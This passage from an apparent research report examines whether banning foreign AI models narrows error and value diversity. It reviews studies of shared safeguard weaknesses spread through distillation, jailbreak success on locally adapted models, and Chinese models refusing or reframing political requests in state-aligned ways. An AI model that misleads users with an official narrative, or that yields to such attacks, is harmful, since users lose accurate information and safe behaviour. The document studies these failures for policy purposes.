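Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The average correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy and for how much their answers differed in meaning. The estimate was negative on all ten sets of questions. It weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 when they measured meaning with two stronger tools, and strengthened to −0.257 when they removed each model's general tendencies to isolate the relation between the two models. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank, so it is a weak guide to any one pair of models.

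Tieman and Markou ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by diversity and compared the 200 most diverse with equally accurate groups. When the five models voted, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6. A regulator could use this method to choose five approved models, but it would avoid only about one wrong answer in ten. Tieman and Markou think the association between diversity and accuracy is modest partly because there is "little diversity to exploit" among current models.

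### Similar answers to open questions

Most requests to chatbots don't have one right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and analysed 25 in detail. They gave each of the 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request. They then converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a set of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

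*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores need a better comparison than the one Jiang and colleagues used. The original paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of them still scored above 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity. Pairs in the original data passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

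Schaeffer and colleagues also got a different result for the best-known example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had reported that these fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a sample of the same data, Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 90.2% of answers, weaving in only 3.3%, and many rarer images in the rest. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. Neither team collected answers from people, so nobody knows whether a group of human writers would have been much more original.

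Similar wording is a poor sign of shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou found that differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers once they held their compression measure fixed. The *Hivemind* results are more relevant to whether a population reads the same ideas everywhere than to whether its models miss the same diagnosis.

### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the usual formula, three models with errors this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

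That figure probably exaggerates the resemblance. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. Two forecasters who always answered close to 50%, with small independent variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

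Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters. Among 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but their movement towards the true outcome explained this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters had already tended to err on the same topics as the models, though this comparison covered only five topics. Spiro suspects the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, domestic models trained on similar writing would probably have them too.

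### Whether more providers help

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the diversity argument against bans. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in price, recent trends and analysts' opinions. Every competent model will buy a share worth $120 if it trades at $100. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value, and measured whether the rest moved together across models.

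Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Sharing a provider made no detectable difference with either of two measures of capability (*p* = 0.39 and 0.28). The researchers conclude that using models from more providers doesn't address the main source of correlated behaviour.

In simulated markets, this similarity was harmless as long as the models had good information. Prices stayed closer to the share's true value as models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up only of models, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with random traders. The proportion of orders that pushed the price toward the true value fell from 100% to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku and 42% for Claude Sonnet.

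These results weaken the case against bans in one respect. If capable models behave alike regardless of who makes them, a country that already has several capable domestic models may gain little from allowing more. All three models in the false-commentary test failed when tested separately, so a mixture of them would probably have failed too.

These results don't show that excluding foreign providers is harmless. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four American companies. If the seven in the trading test came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The list also includes no foreign models, so the test can't show whether a Chinese or French model would have behaved differently.

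The market simulations didn't test a mixture of providers either, since each run used one family of models alongside random traders. In their mathematical appendix, Ross and colleagues divide the shared behaviour into a part common to one family and a part common to everyone in the same environment. Models from different families share only the second part, so by this account mixing families can reduce shared behaviour but not eliminate it.

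Ross and colleagues calculate that averaging over any number of models can't reduce the variance of the remaining behaviour below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for one model. A large group therefore reduces variance about as much as two independent models would. Going from one model to several could halve the variance, while going from ten to twenty would hardly change it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar limit in software. Nogueira and colleagues made failures less correlated by combining models, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. The result depended heavily on which models they combined.

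Because of the link with capability, a ban that leaves a country with weaker models might also make their behaviour less correlated. But each model would make more mistakes, and few governments would accept that in exchange for diversity.

The study is therefore evidence against using the number of providers to measure safety. It does little to weaken the objection to a closed list of one or two models, and it leaves open how much adding a foreign model to a list of domestic ones would help.

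### Weaknesses that students inherit

Bengio and colleagues warn that reliance on a few models creates single points of failure. Applications in health care, finance and education run on the same models, so one fault can affect all three. Repairing a model after deployment can also disrupt the services that depend on it. Bengio and colleagues add that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. Of the notable models released in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, which leaves most other countries with few domestic models to approve.

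Distillation can give separate models a common weakness. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest number of different attacks needed to defeat the safeguards of a chosen share of the models in a group, divided by the size of the group. If each attack works on only one model, an attacker needs almost as many attacks as there are models to defeat most of the group. If the models share a weakness, one or two attacks may be enough.

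The first experiment used small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Training 20 of them on labels from one teacher model reduced the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the group. Each program remained about as hard to attack individually, so testing them separately would have missed the change.

They then trained groups of language models on answers from DeepSeek-R1. In a group of ten small models, resistance to a shared attack fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual resistance fell by 5.3%. For a group of eight larger models from five providers, the average number of attacks needed to defeat every model fell from 5.4 to 4.1. Further training on answers from the American model Claude Opus 4.6 reduced it to 3.8. For a group of six, mostly from the Qwen family, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, then to 1.7 after training on Claude's.

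These numbers depend on how well the researchers searched for attacks, and a better search might find a smaller set. They also mainly compare the same models before and after training, so the extra training itself may have caused some of the decline. To isolate the effect of a common teacher, they would need a second group in which every student had a different teacher.

Even so, the results expose a gap in rules based on nationality. Domestic developers may distil a foreign model before a ban takes effect, or continue to do so secretly afterwards. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' result suggests that the approved models could then remain open to the same attacks as the banned one. Requiring developers to disclose which models they distilled would address this more directly than a rule about where the company is registered.

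### Within and across countries

No study seems to have tested whether error agreement is higher between models from the same country than between models from different countries. Kim and colleagues included the developer's company in their regression but not its nationality. The available evidence comes from small comparisons made for other purposes.

In the closest experiment, Fukui (2026, *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*) asked three American models and China's DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions. Across the ten kinds of question, the correlation between error patterns was at least 0.85 for every pair of models, including those with DeepSeek. Fukui attributes this to training text that all the developers used. But when two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they always give the same answer,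 so how often their wrong answers match can't distinguish one pair from another. Most training text also contains little about writing systems, wherever the developer is.

Two other comparisons suggest that models from the same country are not much more alike than models from different countries. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the answers of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, were almost as similar to those of the American GPT-4o (0.81) as to those of Qwen-Max, another Chinese model (0.82). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that the errors of a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

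Chinese and American models may fail differently on local subjects. In *CIBuzzBench* (2026), a test of Chinese internet slang, the leading American models most often chose English expressions with a similar use but the wrong meaning or tone, while DeepSeek and Qwen were more prone to choosing literal translations. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Chinese models answered every multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank question about traditional Chinese culture correctly, while no American model did. Comparing an American model's answers to those questions with a Chinese model's would have revealed every American mistake. If American models are similarly strong on subjects that Chinese developers neglect, each country would lose a useful check by excluding the other's models.

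*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compared the cultural priorities that Gemini, GPT and Claude attributed to people in nine countries with those that people there reported. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.97, so American models may be poor checks on one another in such cases. A regulator would need a comparison with models from outside the United States, which the study did not include.

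Kim and colleagues have published their data and code, so a first test would be to add the developer's country to their regression:

*E* = *a* + *b*(same country) + *c*(same company) + *d*(same base model) + *e*(same teacher) + terms for accuracy and size.

Here *b* is the extra error agreement between two models from one country after allowing for the other things they share. Researchers would also need to estimate *J*, since two models that choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong may still seldom be wrong together. Both estimates should allow for each question's difficulty. Researchers should also fit the equation without the terms for base models and teachers, because a ban removes foreign models along with whatever different ancestry they have.

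Leaderboard data can't answer this question on its own, because developers often don't disclose their teacher models and most exam questions aren't about local subjects. A fuller study would put the same questions, including some on medicine, law and local history, to models from at least four or five countries in several languages. It would test models that a regulator has excluded as well as those it has approved. If *b* and the corresponding difference in *J* were close to zero even without the ancestry terms, removing a foreign model would reduce diversity about as much as removing an equally accurate domestic one. If they were large, a ban would remove the models most likely to catch domestic models' mistakes.

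## Experiments on whether models carry their country's values

To learn whether a ban on foreign models narrows the values that people encounter, researchers have compared how models from different countries describe politicians and which political requests they refuse. They can't count the mistakes that two models share, as they can with exam questions, because a question such as whether Edward Snowden was right to leak American secrets has no answer key.

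### How models describe political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) studied 19 models. Six were American, four were Chinese, three were Russian, and the rest came from Europe, Israel and the Gulf. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the 2024 preprint in 2026.

The researchers chose 3,991 politically important people, from heads of state to activists. They asked each model to describe each person in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They converted the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and averaged them across the people who shared each of 61 tags, such as support for the European Union.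 Earlier studies had mostly asked models directly for their political opinions, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and ordinary users seldom question a chatbot that way.

Ratings differed by region. Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and models from Arab countries gave them relatively low ones. The language of the question had a similar effect, even within a single model. Buyl and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

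Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from how models judge tone rather than what they wrote. The effect of language also complicates the case against bans. If an American model sounds more like a Chinese one when it answers in Chinese, Chinese speakers lose less variety from a ban than the model's English answers suggest.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, found no significant link between a model's region and its ideology. They put American survey questions to 43 models, ten times each, and sorted the answers on divisive topics such as abortion and immigration into pro-Democrat, pro-Republican and neutral. If *D* and *R* are the numbers of pro-Democrat and pro-Republican answers among *N*, a model's score is

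[(*D* − *R*) / *N*] × [1 − *h* / log₂3].

Here *h* is the entropy of the answers, a measure of inconsistency. It is 0 if every answer falls in the same category and log₂3, about 1.58, if the answers split evenly among the three. A model with eight pro-Democrat answers and two neutral ones scores 0.44 rather than 0.8, because the formula lowers the score for inconsistent answers. Of the 41 models with usable answers, 12 scored as centre-right, 19 as centre-left and 10 as left-leaning.

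The two results are compatible. National differences in values are probably largest on the subjects that matter most to a country's government, and the Chinese government has strong views on Hong Kong activists but little reason to care how a chatbot answers questions about American abortion law. A sample of 41 models could also miss a moderate regional difference, and several models from China and the Middle East had no usable score. On less divisive subjects, including climate change and discrimination, Peng and colleagues found that models from China and the Middle East responded differently from American ones, but that comparison covered only 34 models in four clusters.

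### The same request in a different country

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They drew the questions from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored on social media. The Chinese models refused more often than the foreign ones, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the research institute CEIAS, reports the refusal rates as 30% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the Western ones.

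The gaps narrowed on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu argue that differences in technology and markets can't fully explain them. But they wrote the questions in June 2023, and the foreign models included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now obsolete. A high refusal rate may also mean only that a model tends to refuse political questions of any kind.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ruled out general caution as the cause of refusals by changing only the place named in each request. They tested four American models, four Chinese models and two small open-weight models, which they analysed separately. The larger models were recent, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

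In each request, an ordinary citizen asked for help with something lawful and peaceful. The researchers varied three things across 18 policy topics:

- The setting was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Only the names of the cities and the word for the government changed.
- The task was either to organise other people, for instance in a petition or a strike, or to research and write something alone.
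- The citizen either supported or opposed the government.

This gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 18 = 216 political requests. The table shows how often the models refused them in English.

| Setting | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused to help with the same petition for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

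The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people but only 32.6% of requests to work alone, a difference of 27.1 percentage points. The refusal rate was 15.0 points higher for requests to oppose the government than for requests to support it. Even when citizens wanted to support the government, the models refused 53.7% of requests to organise, compared with 23.6% of requests to work alone. For non-political activities such as a charity book drive, the difference between organising and working alone was only 8 points, so a general tendency to refuse requests to organise doesn't explain the pattern. Political scientists had earlier found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors removed posts that might bring people together but tolerated much criticism.

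The models were less tolerant of criticism than those censors had been. They refused 41.7% of requests to criticise the government even when the citizen planned to work alone. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four correctly classified such criticism as involving no organising 95.2% of the time, while the fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests. The models could evidently tell criticism from organising, so the refusals probably reflect how developers set the limits.

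American models showed weaker versions of both patterns. Their refusal rate was 14.5 percentage points higher for organising than for working alone, and they refused requests about China far more often than otherwise identical requests about other countries. They may have refused because people who organise protests in China face danger, but the experiment didn't test this.

A broader comparison by Liu and colleagues was inconclusive. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 points wider for harmful political requests than for harmful non-political requests of similar severity. But about a quarter of the 70 possible ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese" gave a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded. The strong evidence therefore comes from experiments that change one detail of a request to the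 same model. A simple ranking of countries by refusal rate could depend on which models the researchers chose.

### Law, data and design

Liu and colleagues warn that comparing models by country of origin does not separate the effect of a country's regulations from the effects of training data, architecture and developers' choices. Their experiment shows that the Chinese models treat China differently, but it does not show that Chinese law caused the difference.

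Training data is one alternative explanation. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight et al., 2026) showed that state-coordinated media can affect models that the state doesn't regulate, because developers elsewhere train on the same text. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon and a co-author, 2026) instead traced geopolitical bias to post-training and found that the language of the question amplified it.

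What a restriction can achieve depends on which explanation is right. If the bias comes mainly from text, a government that excludes Chinese models will still admit some influence from Chinese state media through the American models it allows. If it comes mainly from post-training, a domestic developer could start from a Chinese base model and change its answers on political subjects. Both explanations could be partly true, and Liu and colleagues' design can't separate them.

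### From refusal to reframing

When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models more often deflected, redirecting the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Users may not realise that a deflection hasn't answered them, as they would with a refusal. Deflections made up 23.0% of answers to political requests in Chinese and 2.2% in English. The effect of organising was almost unchanged, at 29.2 points, but the gap in refusals between China and foreign countries shrank from about 62 points in English to about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap again, but it was still smaller than in English.

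Models can also give a complete answer that follows the official account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open-weight image-reading models, seven of them Chinese. Across 21,708 trials, the researchers recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning answers that advanced the Chinese government's narrative. One such answer described the column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade, and another called a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre.

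Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became less common overall while state-aligned framing rose steadily.

| Qwen model | Refusal | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

An inspector who counted only refusals would conclude that the newest model was freer than the oldest. Searching for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of state-aligned answers. An inspector would be more likely to catch state-aligned answers by comparing the model's answers with those of a foreign model or with a list of established facts.

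Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged every answer to produce the framing rates. Three human experts checked 200 of the answers. The model had flagged only 44% of the cases that a majority of the experts identified, but 86% of the cases it flagged were correct, so the true rates are probably higher. However, the experts often disagreed about framing. The Qwen models also differed in size and design, so a change in censorship policy may not explain the whole trend.

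The difference between countries was less certain than the trend within Qwen. Chinese models gave state-aligned answers in 12.9% of trials and the two foreign models in 4.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect of language was clearer, as every model, including the American and French ones, gave more state-aligned answers in Chinese than in English.

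*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports a similar shift in Qwen's text-only answers, though on thinner evidence. Of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5 refused one, Qwen3 four and Qwen3.5 none. Their answers to the rest averaged 4.33, 4.83 and 5.00 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). The oldest model already scored close to the top of the scale, so these results are stronger evidence that a low refusal rate can hide heavy steering than they are of a trend.

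### Whether domestic models serve local people better

Supporters of domestic models often argue that foreign models misunderstand local life. If they do, a restriction might give people better answers even if it gave them fewer viewpoints. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on ten models in six languages. It used 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language, drawn from citizenship tests, school and civil service exams, and similar sources. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with a model from the country or region.

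| Questions | GPT-4o | Local or regional model |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 87.6% | HyperClovaX, 71.7% |
| Thai | 72.7% | Typhoon-Llama3, 45.8% |
| Norwegian | 95.0% | Nordic-Llama3, 61.4% |
| French | 98.1% | Mistral-123B, 95.2% |
| Chinese | 81.7% | Qwen2-72B, 85.3% |

Only the Chinese model matched its own country's values better than GPT-4o did. But this isn't a fair test of local training, because the Thai and Nordic models had 8 billion parameters each and GPT-4o is much larger. Nordic-Llama3 is also Swedish, so it wouldn't count as a domestic model in Norway.

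A better test compares each small model with Llama3-8B, the American model that its developers adapted. Typhoon got 45.8% of the Thai questions right, and Llama got 47.1%. Nordic-Llama3 got 61.4% of the Norwegian questions right, and Llama got 62.4%. Local training gave neither model a measurable advantage on these questions. But Korea's HyperClovaX beat the large French and Chinese models on Korean questions by more than 14 points, which suggests that local training can help, even if it doesn't make up for every other advantage of a leading foreign model.

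Fifteen native speakers also rated how well answers and stories fitted local culture, on a scale from 1 to 5. For answers, GPT-4o scored 4.8 in Korean against 4.3 for HyperClovaX, and 5.0 in Norwegian against 1.8 for Nordic-Llama3. But HyperClovaX scored higher for Korean stories, 4.7 against 4.3. With so few raters spread over six languages, the smaller differences mean little.

Chae and colleagues then tried to get small models to produce harmful material despite their safeguards. The attempts succeeded 15.6% of the time on the Llama model and about two to three times as often on the Thai and Nordic models adapted from it. Developers who adapt a foreign model to a local language can therefore weaken its safeguards without meaning to. The researchers used only one method of attack, so the models might rank differently under other methods.

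These models date from 2024 or earlier, and domestic developers may since have caught up or fallen further behind. A government that wants to justify a restriction by claiming that domestic models serve its citizens better would have to repeat the comparison with current models, including the foreign ones it plans to exclude. It would also need to test the models' values as well as their local knowledge, because a model can know the traditional holidays well and still refuse to help with a petition. Qwen2 scored highest on the Chinese questions, and later Qwen models are among those that most often repeated the official account of sensitive events.

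### How much domestic developers differ

Developers in one country can build models with quite different values. Buyl and colleagues found that Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. If the United States banned every foreign model, its citizens would still have access to this range of views and would mainly lose perspectives that American developers don't offer.

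The same study also found differences among Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable than the others to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to those associated with central planning. The two leaned in opposite directions between the United States and Europe on one side and China and Russia on the other. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for the Chinese market, while Alibaba wants to compete abroad.

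Some Chinese models differed from one another even on the most sensitive subjects. Frank had people review 32 Chinese-language answers from each of several models to questions about topics such as Tiananmen and Tibet. The reviewers classed 94% of Qwen2.5's answers and 78% of a DeepSeek model's answers as propaganda. They found no propaganda in the answers from GLM-4, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, and judged 88% of them accurate.

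Newer models from these developers still differ. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 harmless political facts and 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. The table shows how often the Chinese models passed on the claim without weakening it.

| Model | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China | Drop in points |
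|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), dropped less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which dropped 14 to 18 points. A model's Chinese origin doesn't determine its answers.

But Chinese citizens may not benefit from this variety. Quelle and colleagues tested the models in English through OpenRouter, an American service that connects users to many developers' models. A company can add filters to its public service in China, and Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests involving claims critical of China before Kimi could answer. Providers in China must also pass a test of their models' political content before offering the models to the public.

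The results from Liu and colleagues show how little a choice of developers can help when most of them refuse the same requests. On average, the four Chinese models accepted only 13.9% of the requests set in China. Even if no two of them ever accepted the same request, together they could have accepted at most 55.6%, so all four must have refused at least 44.4%. In contrast, at least 77.1% of the requests were accepted by at least one of the four American models. Access to an American model would therefore give a user in China an option that switching between those four domestic models often doesn't provide.

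Buyl and colleagues favour diversity and want regulators to prevent a few models from dominating. But they say their findings may also persuade governments to support domestic models that reflect local views, especially where global developers neglect the local language. A government can support domestic models and preserve diversity if it lets domestic developers disagree with one another and with the state. If it required Z.ai to match DeepSeek's refusals, citizens would lose a viewpoint even though the number of approved models stayed the same.

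## How approval works in China, Russia and US federal purchasing

An approval test can make models more or less alike, depending on its questions and how many wrong answers it allows. China has published a detailed test, and Russia is still drafting one. The United States has no official test, but it sets a condition about values for the models that federal agencies buy.

### Who has to file in China

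China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company or university uses only internally. A company must file a service with the authorities if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators interpret this broadly to include ordinary chatbots.

By 31 October 2026, companies in China had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications, according to the latest count from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办, CAC), in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC's local offices handle registration, a separate procedure for applications that only call on an already filed model. In September and October, 133 services completed filing and 224 applications completed registration.

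A filing usually consists of an application form, a safety assessment, the user agreement, the rules for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Developers do the assessment themselves or hire a testing company. Officials can then test the model with their own questions before they accept the filing.

The assessment follows national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not compulsory, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so a developer would take a risk by ignoring it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely and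 update their models quickly.

### What the Chinese test asks

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Eight fall under "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, gender or region. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

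Many of these risks would also appear in an American developer's own policies. But China applies one list to every developer, and the first group on that list covers risks to the state as well as to the user.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each check |
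| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Developers write the questions themselves, but the main bank needs at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so a developer with a bank of 2,000 can choose the topics of the other 870. Developers must update all the banks at least once a month. They also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk to socialist core values.

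A model could reach the 90% pass mark despite giving prohibited answers to about half the questions it gets on socialist core values. If the 2,000-question bank contained only the minimum of 400 on that subject, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 200. The model could give prohibited answers to 100 of those, pass everything else and still score 90%. The refusal test is much stricter, since a model fails if it answers more than 15 of 300 forbidden questions.

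The third test prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse anything political. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 15 of 300. The model therefore has to discuss China's political system without harming the national image, and the easiest way to do that is to give the official account. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that newer Qwen models refuse less and repeat the government's narrative more, although their experiment didn't test the cause.

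A developer also can't rely entirely on a filter that catches bad answers before users see them. The standard applies the 90% pass mark to "model-generated content", which it defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. It suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. This encourages developers to train the required value choices into the model's weights, where they remain if someone abroad downloads the model and runs it without the developer's filter.

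Other requirements apply to the training data. Before collecting text from a source, developers must check a sample, and they may not use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". That category covers 29 of the 31 risks, including harm to the national image, so a website devoted to criticism of the government would presumably fail. An assessor then checks at least 4,000 training items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

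If every developer leaves out the same sources, their models may share gaps, and Cohen and colleagues showed that adding more models doesn't fill such gaps. The standard slightly offsets this risk by requiring several sources for each language and type of data. It also allows foreign data, including data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, in "reasonable" combination with domestic data.

The accuracy requirement also has a political side, because developers must make answers conform better to both common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". The two will agree on most questions in chemistry, but on a disputed historical event, a developer could satisfy the "mainstream perception" standard by repeating what most people in China have been taught.

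### What 1,245 filed services amount to

Companies are entering China's market in large numbers despite the test, with 133 new filings in two months. The monoculture argument's first premise, that restriction leaves few models, therefore looks weak if we count only domestic services.

But this is a count of services, which is a poor measure of how many different models people use. The 955 registered applications add no models, because each calls a model already on the list. An unknown number of the 1,245 filed services are adaptations of the same open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek. If the errors of all 1,245 had an average correlation of 0.6, the effective number of models would be 1.67, and even with a correlation of 0.2 it would be only 5.

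The CAC's notice doesn't include market shares or base models. If most people use three or four chatbots, the other 1,240 or so protect few people from a shared fault. The CAC requires applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so researchers could fill part of this gap by counting how many of the 955 registered applications depend on each model and weighting the counts by number of users. Tracing the filed models back to their base models would be harder, because the standard only recommends that services disclose which foundation model they use.

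Similarity of values is easier to judge than similarity of errors. All these services are subject to the same standard, with its 31 risks and refusal thresholds, and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it. Yet Quelle and colleagues found a wide gap between Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models, at least outside China, which suggests that developers have some room within the standard or that officials enforce it unevenly.

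### Foreign models in China

The leading American chatbots are not available to the Chinese public. Their developers have not filed them, and OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude users in China. If a foreign service reaches Chinese users without complying with the rules, the CAC can have it blocked. People get around the blocks with virtual private networks, but they can be fined for using an unauthorised one.

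The filing rules bind those who provide a service to the public, so they don't stop a person from downloading a foreign open-weight model and running it at home, or a company from using one for internal work. People with a powerful computer and some technical skill can therefore lawfully get a second opinion from a foreign model. But most people use an app, and they can choose only among services that had to meet the same standard.

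A company might also want to build a public service on foreign weights. Under the February 2024 technical document that preceded the standard, providers using someone else's base model were told to choose one that had been through filing. The requirements of the 2025 standard contain no such clause. A service built on a foreign model would still have to pass the tests, so it might make different errors from services built on domestic models, but the permitted views would be the same.

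### Russia's two statuses

Russia's law no. 243-FZ was signed on 26 July 2026 and took effect on 1 September, but developers' obligations begin only on 1 March 2027. It covers models with at least a billion parameters, including many that run on a laptop. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes the law as a bargain in which developers accept state requirements in return for support, influence over policy and possibly a protected market.

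A developer can apply for one of two statuses, "sovereign" or "national". For either, the developer must be a Russian legal entity. The law firm Firm.One explains in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) ("The law on support for AI technologies") that this means the Russian state or Russian citizens without a second nationality control more than 50% of the votes. The model must generate and store its answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

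The statuses differ in where the model comes from. The developer of a sovereign model must be able to reproduce all of its development, including training, without outside help. A national model may contain foreign components if they have an open licence.

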